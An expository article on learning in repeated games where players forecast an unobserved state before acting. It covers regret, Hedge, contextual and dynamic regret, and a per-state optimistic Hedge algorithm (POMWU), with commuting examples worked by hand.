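# Repeated games in which players forecast the state of nature before acting, and what wrong forecasts cost

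## What is the situation, and how is a player's success measured?

In a repeated game, the same players play many rounds. In each round, every player chooses an action and incurs a cost that depends on what all of them chose. The theory of learning in games studies how well players do when they adjust their behaviour from round to round, and what their play settles into. Much of that theory assumes that the game itself stays fixed. In practice, the cost of an action often also depends on the state of nature, an outside condition that changes between rounds and that nobody sees until after acting. Players can still try to forecast it. *Prediction-aware Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal framework for this situation.

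Commuting is one example. Every morning, drivers choose between a road over a mountain pass and a longer road through the valley. Travel time on each road depends on how many others take it, the weather, and surface conditions. A driver does not know before leaving whether the pass has iced over, but she can guess from last night's temperature and the radio report.

### One round, step by step

1. Nature fixes the state, here "clear" or "ice". The players do not see it.
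2. Each player looks at its covariates, which are whatever it can observe before acting (temperature, a weather report), and forecasts the state. Players with different covariates may well reach different forecasts.
3. All players act at the same time. Each picks a mixed strategy, which is a list of probabilities, one for each of its actions, and draws an action from it.
4. Each player pays a cost that depends on everybody's actions and on the true state.
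5. The state comes to light, and each player learns what every one of its actions would have cost in that round.

Between rounds, a player can revise its forecasting rule and its strategy. The framework allows forecasts from any source. A round in which a player's forecast differs from the true state is a misprediction, and L is the number of mispredictions one player makes over the whole game.

The last step relies on a strong assumption called full-information feedback. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, contrasts an investor with a doctor. The investor sees the next day's prices of all stocks, including the ones she did not buy, so she can work out how any other portfolio would have done. The doctor sees only the outcome of the treatment she gave. Drivers on their own are in a position closer to the doctor's, but a navigation service that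 publishes travel times for every road puts them in one closer to the investor's. A player in the framework learns somewhat more than that morning's travel times, because she learns the expected cost of each action, averaged over the other players' randomization.

### What a round costs

There are J players, each with K actions, and they play T rounds. Fix one player and one round. Once the other players have settled on their mixed strategies and nature on a state, each action a has an expected cost ℓ(a). A player who uses the mixed strategy w, with probability w(a) on action a, then expects to pay

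Σ_a w(a) ℓ(a).

The expected cost is linear in the mixed strategy, so moving a tenth of the probability from one road to the other changes it by a tenth of the difference between the two roads' costs. Neither randomizing nor switching roads from one day to the next adds any cost.

Capitaine and colleagues write the cost of a joint choice of actions as an inner product of two vectors, one that depends on the actions and one that represents the state. When there are finitely many states, any table of costs can be written this way, using a state vector with a 1 in the position of the current state and 0 everywhere else, and an action vector that lists the cost of the joint choice in each state.

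The framework also assumes that costs lie between −1 and 1, where a negative cost is a gain. Any bounded cost can be rescaled to fit this range. The assumption that there are only finitely many states, m of them, matters more, because the resulting method keeps a separate learning algorithm for each state. The modeller must therefore be able to list the states, and each must occur often enough for its algorithm to learn something. Real road conditions vary continuously, so the modeller has to sort them into bins.

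Finally, the states are exogenous, meaning the players cannot influence them. This assumption would fail if a road broke up on Tuesday because too many lorries used it on Monday. Congestion is compatible with it, because today's traffic jam comes from today's choices and is already included in the cost function. In Seldin's medical example, treating one patient does not change the condition of the next, but a second treatment of the same patient starts from the condition the first one left her in. When actions change the state, players have to plan ahead, and the right model is a Markov game, in which the next state depends on the current one and on what everyone does. *Contextual Games* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2021) points out that equilibrium strategies in Markov games require backward induction, with considerable computation and coordination between players.

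Exogenous states need not be random or favorable to the player, and nature may pick them in the most awkward order possible. Sessa and colleagues even let nature take past rounds into account. The mathematics still holds in that case, but the usual measures of success become harder to interpret. They compare a player's results with how another strategy would have done on the same sequence of states. If play shapes the sequence, another strategy would have met different states, so the comparison no longer describes anything that could have happened. This problem is relevant to *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (Xia, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same protocol to language models playing poker. Its "state" is a label for things like how an opponent is currently adapting or what phase a reputation is in. Opponents adapt to what a player does, so the assumption that states are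 exogenous is weakest there.

### Regret

Total cost is a poor measure of how well a player did, because in an icy winter everybody's total is high. The usual remedy is to subtract what a sensible benchmark would have paid over the same rounds. The difference is the player's regret. In the plainest version the benchmark is the best single action in hindsight:

regret = (the player's total cost) − min_a Σ_t ℓ_t(a),

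where ℓ_t(a) is the expected cost of action a in round t. The comparison holds the other players' moves fixed, as *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) spells out. So regret does not tell a driver what her winter would have been like had she always taken the valley, since the others might have responded. It tells her how the valley would have done against the traffic that actually occurred.

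A player is said to have no regret when its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per round goes to zero. No deterministic rule can guarantee this. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives the following argument, restated here in costs instead of payoffs. Suppose an adversary can work out which action the rule will choose next, and assigns a cost of 1 to that action and 0 to all the others. After T rounds the player's total cost is T. But some action was chosen in at most half of the rounds, and always playing that action would have cost at most T/2. The regret is therefore at least T/2 for any deterministic rule, which is why players use mixed strategies.

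### Hedge

The standard algorithm for keeping regret small is Hedge, which also goes by the names multiplicative weights and exponential weights. Let C(a) be the total cost that action a would have had in all the rounds so far. Hedge plays action a with probability

p(a) = exp(−η C(a)) / Σ_b exp(−η C(b)).

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, a positive number that the player picks. All actions start out equally likely, and each action's weight then shrinks exponentially with its past cost. The player needs full-information feedback because the formula uses the past cost of every action, including those not taken.

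For costs between 0 and 1, Seldin proves that Hedge's expected regret is at most

ln K / η + η T / 2.

The proof tracks the total weight W = Σ_a exp(−η C(a)), which starts at K because each of the K actions starts with weight 1. In a round where Hedge's expected cost is h, W is multiplied by at most exp(−η h + η²/2). If Hedge's total expected cost is high, W must therefore become very small. But W is always at least the weight of the best action, exp(−η C*), where C* is that action's total cost, so Hedge's total expected cost cannot be much more than C*. Multiplying the T factors and taking logarithms gives the bound above.

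The first term is the price of starting out with no idea which of the K actions is good, and a larger η reduces it. The second is the price of overreacting to individual rounds, and a larger η raises it. Setting η = √(2 ln K / T) balances them and gives a regret of at most √(2 T ln K). With five routes and 10,000 mornings this is about 179, or 0.018 per morning. When costs run from −1 to 1 instead, the player can add 1 to each cost and halve it before feeding it to Hedge, and the bound on the original scale doubles, to about 0.036 per morning. (This choice of η requires knowing T in advance. A player who doesn't can restart the algorithm on longer and longer stretches, for a somewhat worse constant.)

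No algorithm can do much better than Hedge against arbitrary costs. If a separate fair coin toss sets each cost to 0 or 1, any algorithm has an expected total cost of T/2, because past tosses carry no information about the next one. But when T and K are large, the best of the K actions will, by luck, have a total cost below T/2 by roughly √(T ln K / 2). That gap is half of Hedge's bound, so the bound can be improved only by a constant factor. The costs a player faces in a game are usually more predictable than coin tosses, because they come from other players who are also learning and who change their strategies gradually, so faster rates are possible.

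### What no-regret play settles into

Regret is measured for one player at a time, but it also relates to the game as a whole through the coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over the players' joint actions under which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others keep following the distribution.

Suppose two drivers choose between two roads, and each has a loss of 1 if they end up on the same road and 0 otherwise. Every morning a navigation service tosses a coin to decide which driver goes over the pass and which goes through the valley, so both always have a loss of 0. If one driver committed to taking the pass every day, whatever the service told her, she would meet the other driver half the time and have an average loss of 1/2. Neither driver gains by opting out in this way, so the coin toss is a coarse correlated equilibrium.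 It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the drivers' choices depend on each other, and in a Nash equilibrium each player randomizes independently.

If all players have small regret, their average play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose one of the T past rounds is picked at random and everyone plays as they did in that round. A player's expected cost is then its average cost over the game. If it had committed to a fixed action instead, its expected cost would have been that action's average cost against the same opponents. It could therefore gain at most its regret divided by T. So average play is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error ε, where ε is at most the largest regret of any player divided by T. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) states the result in this form. In Hartline's exact version, play has no regret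 if and only if its empirical distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In the example with five routes and 10,000 mornings, if all the drivers run Hedge, none of them could save more than about 0.036 per morning by committing to a single route.

This conclusion concerns only the average over rounds, and the strategies themselves may keep changing forever. The equilibrium notion is also loose, because it only considers whether a player would gain by committing to a fixed action before hearing a mediator's recommendation. Hartline gives an example from a variant of rock-paper-scissors with heavy penalties for ties, in which the mediator recommends either scissors to the first player and paper to the second, or the reverse, with equal chances. Neither player gains by committing in advance, but a player who has just been told to play paper knows that the opponent has been told to play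 scissors, and would do better with rock. Correlated equilibrium is stricter because it also rules out gains from switching after hearing the recommendation. To reach it, players need to keep a more demanding kind of regret low.

Players do not aim for a Nash equilibrium here because simple learning rules cannot be expected to find one quickly in general games. There is no known efficient way to compute one, even for somebody who sees the whole game. The most important exception is the two-player zero-sum game, where the average strategies of no-regret players approach Nash equilibria.

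### Contextual regret

With changing states, the best single action becomes an undemanding benchmark. A driver who always takes the valley does fairly well over a winter, but anyone who knew the roads would take the pass on clear days. Contextual regret compares the player with someone who does know. Its benchmark may use a different strategy in each state, but must stick to the same strategy whenever that state recurs. Write z for a state and Z_t for the state in round t. For each z, let π*(z) be the strategy with the lowest total cost over just those rounds in which z occurred. Then

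contextual regret = Σ_t [ (the player's cost in round t) − (the cost of π*(Z_t) in round t) ].

The example has four mornings, two clear and two icy. The costs of the two roads change from one clear morning to the other, and from one icy morning to the other, because the other drivers divide differently between the roads.

| Round | True state | Forecast | Cost of pass | Cost of valley | Driver's strategy | Driver's cost |
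| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | clear | clear | 0.2 | 0.6 | half and half | 0.4 |
| 2 | ice | clear | 0.9 | 0.3 | pass | 0.9 |
| 3 | clear | clear | 0.5 | 0.4 | pass | 0.5 |
| 4 | ice | ice | 0.8 | 0.4 | valley | 0.4 |

The driver starts with no experience and splits her probability evenly. In round 1 she learns that the pass is better when it is clear. In round 2 she forecasts a clear road, takes the pass and hits ice. She then learns from full-information feedback that the valley would have cost 0.3, so when she correctly forecasts ice in round 4, she takes the valley. Her total cost is 2.2.

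Always taking the pass would have given a total loss of 2.4, and always taking the valley 1.7, so her ordinary regret is 2.2 − 1.7 = 0.5. The benchmark for contextual regret uses the best route for each state. Over the two clear mornings, the total loss is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 for the pass and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 for the valley, so the benchmark takes the pass. Over the two icy mornings, it is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 for the pass and 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 for the valley, so the benchmark takes the valley. The benchmark's total loss is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, and her contextual regret is 2.2 − 1.4 = 0.8.

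Of her 0.8 regret, 0.2 comes from round 1, because she had not yet learned which road to take, and 0.6 comes from round 2, because her forecast was wrong. Rounds 3 and 4 add nothing. In round 3 the valley happened to cost less than the pass, 0.4 against 0.5, but the benchmark's cost is still 0.5 because it has to treat all clear mornings alike. A benchmark that could choose the lowest-cost road every morning would have had a total cost of 1.3. Regret against that benchmark is called dynamic regret, and hers is 0.9.

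Contextual regret is never smaller than ordinary regret, because the contextual benchmark is the best of a set of rules that includes always taking the same road. For the same kind of reason, dynamic regret is never smaller than contextual regret. With only one state, contextual regret equals ordinary regret.

### When the players see the state

Sessa and colleagues introduced contextual games and measured success in them by contextual regret. In their model, nature reveals the state at the start of each round, before the players act, so there is nothing to forecast. Their example is also traffic, with drivers who can see the current capacity of the roads. Work on Stackelberg games with side information, in which one player moves first and the others respond, makes the same assumption. Under this assumption, a driver in the table would have known about the ice in round 2 and would only have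 had to learn what to do in each state. Sessa and colleagues show that with finitely many states and full information, a player can always learn this with contextual regret of order √(m T ln K), whatever nature and the other players do.

Capitaine and colleagues keep the same benchmark but reveal the state only after the player acts, and the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a fair coin decides each morning whether there is ice, and the covariates give no information about it. The pass has a loss of 0 when clear and 1 when icy, and the valley's losses are the reverse. Every strategy then has an expected total loss of T/2, while the benchmark, which takes the right road in each state, has a loss of zero. No learning algorithm can therefore prevent contextual regret from growing in proportion to T. Any useful bound for this setting has to depend on the quality of the forecasts, which Capitaine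 and colleagues measure by L, the number of mispredictions.

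## Why not simply treat the game as one that changes over time?

If nature changes the state from round to round, the players in effect play a different game each time, and a sizeable literature already covers such time-varying games. In its methods, the players learn from each round's costs and need neither forecasts nor a list of states, but the guarantees get worse the more the game changes. These guarantees are useful when the game changes rarely or slowly, but almost useless when it changes every day, even on a schedule that anybody could read off a calendar. Capitaine and colleagues set out to fill this gap.

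### Dynamic regret

Work on time-varying games often measures success by dynamic regret, whose benchmark may choose a new action in every round:

dynamic regret = Σ_t [ (the player's cost in round t) − min_a ℓ_t(a) ].

*Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (Crippa, Gur and Light, 2025) gives a pricing example that shows why such a strict benchmark is useful. Two sellers compete over a season, and each can charge 1 or 2. In the first half, customers care little about price, and charging 2 earns more whatever the rival does. Halfway through, customers become more sensitive to price, after which charging 1 earns more whatever the rival does. Any single price is wrong for half the season, so a seller can have no ordinary regret and still earn less than if it had switched prices halfway, by an amount proportional to T. Crippa and colleagues simulated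 two sellers who both use Exp3, a relative of Hedge for players who see only the payoff of the action they took. Play settled on the high price in the first half but did not converge to the low price in the second, because Exp3 works from cumulative payoffs and the high price's first-half advantage takes a long time to outweigh.

No player can keep dynamic regret small if the game can change arbitrarily. Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning in Time-Varying Games* that an adversary can always make the player lose something in every round. Any useful guarantee therefore has to depend on how much the game changes, and the results differ mainly in how they measure the change.

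### What the bounds charge for

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games*, study two players, one of whom pays whatever the other gains. A matrix A_t with entries between −1 and 1 lists the row player's costs in round t, and neither player knows it before acting. They measure the movement of the matrices in three ways:

- P, the path length, adds up the distances between each round's Nash equilibrium and the next one's. The distance between two mixed strategies is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, so a complete switch from one action to another counts as 2. If a round has several equilibria, P uses the sequence that moves least.
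- V, the payoff variation, adds up the squares of the largest change in any matrix entry from one round to the next.
- W adds up, over the rounds, the largest gap between an entry of A_t and the same entry of the average matrix.

Either P or V can grow in proportion to T while the other stays small. Suppose two people play matching pennies every day and the stakes alternate between full and half. The equilibrium is always to toss a fair coin, so P is zero, but V grows in proportion to T. Now suppose two roads are almost equally good, and the better one changes daily. Then P grows in proportion to T while V stays tiny.

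Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that needs to know none of these quantities in advance. When both players use it, it keeps what they call dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret to at most the order of

min( √((1+P)(1+V)) + P, 1 + W ),

up to logarithmic factors. This regret is the gap between the row player's total cost and the total it would have paid if both players had played an equilibrium in every round. It generally differs from either player's own dynamic regret, although the two coincide in the alternating game below. If the matrix changes only three times in 10,000 rounds, then P and V are at most 12 each, and the expression is at most 25. For such a game the approach does very well without any forecasting.

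P and V appear because of how the algorithms learn. The algorithms take small steps, so each time the benchmark moves they need some rounds to catch up, and P counts those moves. They are also optimistic, meaning they guess the next cost and act partly on that guess. The usual guess is that the last cost will recur, so these methods do contain a forecaster, but one that always predicts no change. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (discussed below) describes the prediction error of standard optimistic learning as the one-step change in payoffs. V adds up the part of that error that comes from changes in the game itself.

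Duvocelle and colleagues consider strongly monotone games, which have a single Nash equilibrium toward which the players' payoff gradients pull them. They use a related measure, the squared distance between play and the current equilibrium. If the equilibrium's total drift over T rounds is of order T^r, the sum of these squared distances is of order T^((2+r)/3). When r = 1/2, the average squared distance per round falls like T^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. When r = 1, the average need not fall.

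P can be large even when payoffs barely change, because a tiny change can make a Nash equilibrium jump, as in the example of the two nearly equal roads. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by measuring path length along a sequence of approximate equilibria and adding a term for the approximation error. In some sequences of games, P is at least T/2 while this refined path length is arbitrarily close to zero. For optimistic gradient descent in zero-sum games, the paper shows that the squared equilibrium gaps (how much a player could gain by switching) add up to at most the order of 1 plus the refined path length plus V.

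### Where the bounds stand now

*Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (2026) proves that every finite game with full information that never changes has learning rules that keep each player's regret below a constant, however long they play. But *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) shows that, for a learning rule based on optimistic Hedge, dynamic regret grows at least like log T in some fixed zero-sum games.

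Meng, Lei and Liu (2025), in *A Modular Algorithm for Non-Stationary Online Convex-Concave Optimization*, largely settle the worst case for two-player zero-sum games that change over time. They add up the two players' dynamic regrets against a benchmark whose path has length at most P. Whatever the players do, some sequence of games makes this sum at least of order √((1+P)T), and their algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of that bound. If P is proportional to T, the worst-case regret is also at least proportional to T, and no better algorithm can avoid this as long as the analysis considers only how far the benchmark moves.

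Recent work has also questioned what these measures capture. Vyas and Bullins (2026), in *Online Min-Max Optimization*, construct a sequence of games in which dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret stays constant while the players' average strategies remain a fixed distance from the equilibrium of all the games added together. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games*, give an example in which players have zero dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret without ever playing an equilibrium, because their payoffs happen to equal the equilibrium payoffs. Liu and colleagues propose a measure that gives recent rounds more weight. Their bounds on it still include the drift of the equilibrium, and they note that exact tracking is impossible when equilibria move arbitrarily fast.

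### A game that swaps every round

The alternating game of Capitaine and colleagues isolates the problem. In commuting terms, a works crew blocks the valley road on odd days and the pass on even days. The driver, who is the row player, loses 1 on the blocked road and 0 on the open one. The column player gains whatever she loses, but its two actions have identical effects.

| Round | Cost of pass | Cost of valley | Driver's equilibrium strategy | Added to P | Added to V |
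| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | pass | | |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | valley | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | pass | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | valley | 2 | 1 |

The driver's equilibrium strategy moves as far as possible every round, which adds 2 to P. The column player is indifferent, so it can play half and half in every round and add nothing. Every entry of the matrix changes by 1 each round, which adds 1² = 1 to V. Over T rounds, P is therefore 2T and V is T, except for a possible difference in the first round. (Capitaine and colleagues list the driver's two strategies in the opposite order, as if she wanted high numbers, but the distances are the same.) Every entry of the average matrix is 1/2, and each round's entries are all 1/2 away from it, so W is T/2.

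With T = 10,000, the left-hand expression in the bound of Zhang and colleagues is about 34,000 and the right-hand one is 5,001. So even without its constants and logarithms, the bound allows a cost of 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 the driver can get by tossing a coin every morning.

Standard learning does fail here, so the bound is not just overly pessimistic. Hedge splits evenly in odd rounds, when both roads have the same past total, and puts slightly more weight on the blocked road in even rounds. With the learning rate from the previous section, its total cost over 10,000 rounds is about 5,015. Its ordinary regret is only about 15, since either road alone would have cost 5,000, but its dynamic regret is the full 5,015. Optimistic Hedge uses yesterday's costs as its forecast for today, so from round 2 on it puts more weight on the blocked road every day.

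No analysis can produce a useful bound for the alternating game from P, V and W alone. Suppose the crew tosses a fair coin each night to decide which road to block. The blocked road then changes only about half the time, so P is about T and V about T/2, while W is still about T/2. By these measures, the random game moves no more than the alternating one. But as with the coin toss for ice in the previous section, no strategy can avoid an expected regret of T/2 in the random game. Any guarantee that grows with P, V and W and holds for the random game must therefore allow a regret of about T/2 in the alternating game too. This is because P, V and W measure how much the game changes, but not how predictable the changes are.

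A one-bit forecast is enough to fix this. The state is "odd" or "even", and the driver keeps one copy of Hedge for each. Within a state the costs never change. With a learning rate of 1, the probability that a copy puts on the blocked road starts at 0.5 and then falls to 0.27, 0.12, 0.05 and so on. These probabilities add up to less than 1, so her total cost over both copies is below 2, whether she drives for a month or for 10,000 days. She can guess the state on the first day, because both copies still split evenly between the roads and a wrong guess makes no difference. After that, she can infer each day's state from the previous day's.

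Some work on time-varying games has moved in this direction. Anagnostides and colleagues note that the V term disappears from their bound if the players know the sequence of games in advance, although the path length remains. Meng and colleagues use several predictors of the next payoff function, and their algorithm's regret is at most about the total error of the best predictor. In the alternating game, a predictor that repeats the game from two rounds ago is wrong at most twice, so the bound becomes nearly constant. Their method is for two-player zero-sum games, and the players compute their strategies jointly from a prediction of the whole payoff function. Capitaine and colleagues allow any number of players, each with its own forecasts. A player has to forecast only the state, and can learn from experience what each action costs in it.

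### Between ordinary and dynamic regret

The benchmark may use one strategy for the whole game in ordinary regret, one for each of the m states in contextual regret, and one for each of the T rounds in dynamic regret. If every round had its own state, contextual regret would equal dynamic regret. The two are also equal in the alternating game, because costs never change within a state, so the driver with two copies of Hedge has low dynamic regret too.

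Contextual regret is generally a weaker standard, because it ignores changes within a single state. Suppose a winter has 100 clear mornings. On the first 50, the pass costs 0.2 and the valley 0.6. Then a landslide narrows the pass, and on the other 50 the costs are reversed. A benchmark that must choose the same road every clear morning has a total cost of 40 on either road. A driver whose total cost is also 40 therefore has no contextual regret, even though switching roads after the landslide would have reduced the total to 20.

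Costs also shift within a state, because the other players change their routes as they learn. Contextual regret ignores this movement as well, and a stronger guarantee is hard to get. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can keep the players' total dynamic regret growing more slowly than T in general games, even with two players and a game that never changes. If both players had small dynamic regret, then in a typical round each would be playing almost the best response to the other. Their strategies would form an approximate Nash equilibrium, and it is believed that no efficient algorithm can find one in general games.

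Anagnostides and colleagues and Crippa and colleagues both respond by limiting how often the benchmark may switch. Crippa and colleagues show, under mild conditions on the learning rules, that play tracks the changing coarse correlated equilibria if the number of changes in the game grows more slowly than T and the benchmark may switch at least that often. If the benchmark may switch less often than a player's payoffs change, the tracking error can be proportional to T. The alternating game exceeds any such limit because it changes every day. Contextual regret instead limits the benchmark to m strategies, among which it may switch every day. That suits a game that moves among a few recurring conditions, but it suits a landslide badly unless the modeller splits "clear" into "clear before the landslide" and "clear after it". The driver then has one more state to forecast and one more learner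 to train from scratch.

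## How does keeping one learner for each state work?

Each extra learner slows learning, even for a player who always knows the state. Suppose a driver can tell before leaving whether the pass is clear or icy, as in the contextual games of Sessa and colleagues. She keeps one copy of Hedge for each state. Each morning she uses the copy for that day's state to choose her route, and afterwards she updates only that copy, so each copy learns from only some of the days.

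### What splitting costs

Let n_z be the number of rounds in state z. The copy for z is an ordinary Hedge algorithm that runs for n_z rounds, so for costs between 0 and 1 its regret is at most ln K / η + η n_z / 2. The numbers n_z add up to T, so summing over the m states gives

contextual regret ≤ m ln K / η + η T / 2.

With η = √(2 m ln K / T) this comes to √(2 m T ln K). The driver can use this one learning rate in every copy, and she does not need to know how often each state will occur. Only the starting-up term has grown compared with a single learner, because she now starts from ignorance m times. With five routes, four states and 10,000 mornings the bound is about 359, against 179 for one learner. (Costs from −1 to 1 double these figures, as before.)

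If the driver knew the n_z in advance, she could tune each copy separately and keep its regret to at most √(2 n_z ln K). The sum of these bounds is largest when the four states are equally common. If one state takes 9,700 mornings and the other three take 100 each, the sum falls to about 230. Her guarantee is still weakest in the rare states, where the bound is 0.18 per morning, ten times the figure for the common state.

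The larger bound is measured against a stricter benchmark, so comparing the two bounds does not settle whether to split. Splitting gives the better guarantee once the best route for each state would have saved at least 180 in total over the best single route, or 0.018 per morning. If ice makes less difference than that on a driver's roads, one learner gives the better guarantee.

The factor √m is unavoidable if the states are unrelated. Suppose fair coins set all the costs, as in the argument that Hedge is close to optimal. The benchmark now uses the luckiest route in each state separately. With T/m rounds per state, that route beats the average one by about √((T/m) ln K / 2). Over m states, this adds up to about √(m T ln K / 2), half the upper bound. Sessa and colleagues also note that the √(mT) rate is optimal for finitely many states, even with full information. A player can do better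 only if the states are similar enough for data from one to help in another.

### Optimistic Hedge

Coin tosses are a pessimistic model of a game, because the other players change their strategies only gradually. Optimistic Hedge uses this by adding a guess M(a) of the next cost to the past total C(a):

p(a) = exp(−η (C(a) + M(a))) / Σ_b exp(−η (C(b) + M(b))).

The algorithm usually guesses that the last cost will recur, which amounts to counting that cost twice. Rakhlin and Sridharan showed in 2013 that this small change gives much faster learning in two-player zero-sum games. Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues extended the idea to any number of players and any payoffs in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (2015).

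Suppose the guess is always right. Let W be the total weight, as in the proof of Hedge's bound, and let h be the player's expected cost in a round. The player's weights already include this round's costs, so, because the exponential function is convex, W shrinks by at least the factor exp(−η h). The proof then continues as for plain Hedge, but without the extra η²/2, and gives a regret of at most ln K / η, which the player can make as small as she likes by raising η.

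Real guesses are wrong by some amount, and Syrgkanis and colleagues show what the errors cost. Let d_t be the largest change in any action's cost between round t − 1 and round t, and let s_t be the distance the player's strategy moves in the same step. Then

regret ≤ ln K / η + η Σ_t d_t² − (1 / 4η) Σ_t s_t².

The middle term replaces the η T / 2 of plain Hedge and is small if costs change slowly. The last term is negative, which helps when every player runs the algorithm. In a fixed game, a player's costs change only because the other players change their strategies, and d_t is at most the sum of the others' s_t. If all J players use η = 1/(2(J − 1)) and we add up their bounds, the negative terms cancel the middle terms. The sum of the players' regrets is then at most 2J(J − 1) ln K. For two drivers with five routes, that is about 6.4, however many mornings they drive.

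The sum of the players' regrets can be small even when one player's regret is large, because another's negative regret can offset it. To bound a single player's regret, Syrgkanis and colleagues use the fact that no player's strategy moves by more than 2η per round. With a suitable η, each player's regret is at most (ln K + 4) √(J − 1) T^(1/4). For two drivers with five routes and 10,000 mornings, this bound is 56 each, compared with 179 for Hedge.

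The last loss is a bad guess for the next one if losses swing back and forth quickly. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, consider a small oscillation in a player's losses that repeats every q rounds. Under Optimistic Hedge, the oscillation adds regret in each round approximately in proportion to 1/2 − cos(2π/q). For plain Hedge, the expression is always 1/2. With Optimistic Hedge, it is close to −1/2 for a very long period, so the oscillation lowers the player's regret. It is zero at a period of six rounds and 1/2 at a period of four, where the guess makes no difference.

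At a period of two, which is the alternating game, the expression is 3/2, three times the figure for plain Hedge. Over 10,000 days of that game, plain Hedge had an ordinary regret of about 15, and optimistic Hedge has about 44 with the same learning rate.

### POMWU, line by line

POMWU, the algorithm of Capitaine and colleagues, runs a separate copy of optimistic Hedge for each state. For each state z, the player stores two lists with one number per action. The list ρ_z holds the weights, and Ψ_z holds the costs from the last time z occurred.

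1. Before the game, set all weights equal and all stored costs to zero.
2. At the start of a round, forecast the state. Call the forecast ẑ.
3. Choose action a with probability proportional to ρ_ẑ(a) exp(−η Ψ_ẑ(a)). This is optimistic Hedge with the forecast state's memory.
4. After acting, observe the true state z and the cost ℓ(a) that each action would have had.
5. Replace Ψ_z by ℓ.
6. Multiply each weight ρ_z(a) by exp(−η ℓ(a)).

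The player uses the forecast only in lines 2 and 3. She has to act on it because she has no better information at that point. By the time she learns from the round, she knows the true state, so she uses the costs to update the learner for that state.

(Capitaine and colleagues have the player store a whole matrix, from which she could work out her costs in other states too. The algorithm only ever combines a stored matrix with its own state, though, so the list of costs in the realized state is enough.)

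The guess for an icy morning is now the cost from the last icy morning, which may have been weeks ago. In the regret bound for one copy, d_t therefore measures the change between consecutive visits to the same state, and a swing between states adds nothing to the bound. In the alternating game, the terms d_t² add up to T for a single learner but only to 2 for two copies, because each copy's guess is wrong only on its first day, when the stored costs are still zero.

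The player has little bookkeeping to do. She stores 2mK numbers, and in each round she reads one copy and updates one copy, however many states there are.

Lines 3 and 6 don't depend on Hedge. Xia and colleagues use the same routing to train language models for poker, with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO in place of Hedge's update. They keep the learners separate so that a wrong forecast, though it hurts the player in that round, does not "pollute" what the player has learned about other states.

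### Five mornings by hand

A small example shows why this works. The pass costs 0 when clear and 1 when icy, and the valley costs 1 when the pass is clear and 0 when it is icy. The driver uses η = ln 2, so a cost of 1 halves a weight and a cost of 0 leaves it unchanged. All weights start at 1, since only their ratios matter. On the third morning she forecasts a clear pass but finds ice. The table lists each pair of weights with the pass first.

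| Morning | True state | Forecast | Probability of taking the pass | Expected cost | Clear copy's weights afterwards | Ice copy's weights afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | clear | clear | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | ice | ice | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1, 1/2 | 1/2, 1 |
| 3 | ice | clear | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1, 1/2 | 1/4, 1 |
| 4 | clear | clear | 4/5 | 1/5 | 1, 1/4 | 1/4, 1 |
| 5 | ice | ice | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1, 1/4 | 1/8, 1 |

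On morning 3 she acts through the clear copy. Its weights are 1 for the pass and 1/2 for the valley, and its stored costs are 0 and 1, so the guess halves the valley's weight to 1/4. She therefore takes the pass with probability 4/5. Had she forecast ice, she would have acted through the ice copy and taken the pass with probability only 1/5. The wrong forecast adds 3/5 to her expected cost that morning.

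The wrong forecast on morning 3 does not hurt her on later mornings. The clear copy has the same weights after morning 3 as before, so on morning 4 she takes the pass with probability 4/5, just as she would have without the mistake. The ice copy learns from the icy morning even though she had not forecast ice. After five mornings, both copies have the same weights they would have if all five forecasts had been right.

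Suppose she had instead used the icy morning's costs to update the clear copy, which she had acted through. Its weights would have become 1/2 for each route, with stored costs of 1 for the pass and 0 for the valley. On morning 4, a clear morning with a correct forecast, she would have taken the valley with probability 2/3, and her expected cost would have been 2/3 instead of 1/5. The ice copy would also have missed an update, so on morning 5 she would have taken the icy pass with probability 1/5 instead of 1/9.

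Capitaine and colleagues use a different formulation of POMWU in their proofs, based on mirror descent, and state that it produces the same strategies. It does if the forecasts are right. After a wrong forecast, however, the formulation as printed starts the update from the forecast state's weights and stores the result in the realized state's copy. On morning 3 that would overwrite the ice copy with 1/2 and 1/2, and on morning 5 the driver would take the icy pass with probability 1/3. The version in the numbered list keeps every copy's memory intact.

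### With perfect forecasts the game splits

When all the players run POMWU and all their forecasts are right, every driver acts through her ice copy on an icy morning. The costs depend on the ice and on the drivers' strategies, and every driver then updates only her ice copy. Clear mornings don't affect the ice copies, so the icy mornings, taken in order, go exactly as they would if the same drivers had played n_ice rounds of a game that is always icy, using ordinary optimistic Hedge.

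The game thus splits into m independent, unchanging games. If a learning rule keeps a player's regret below R(n) after n rounds of any unchanging game, the player's contextual regret is at most the sum of R(n_z) over the states. In each state, average play also approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of that state's game, more slowly in rarer states.

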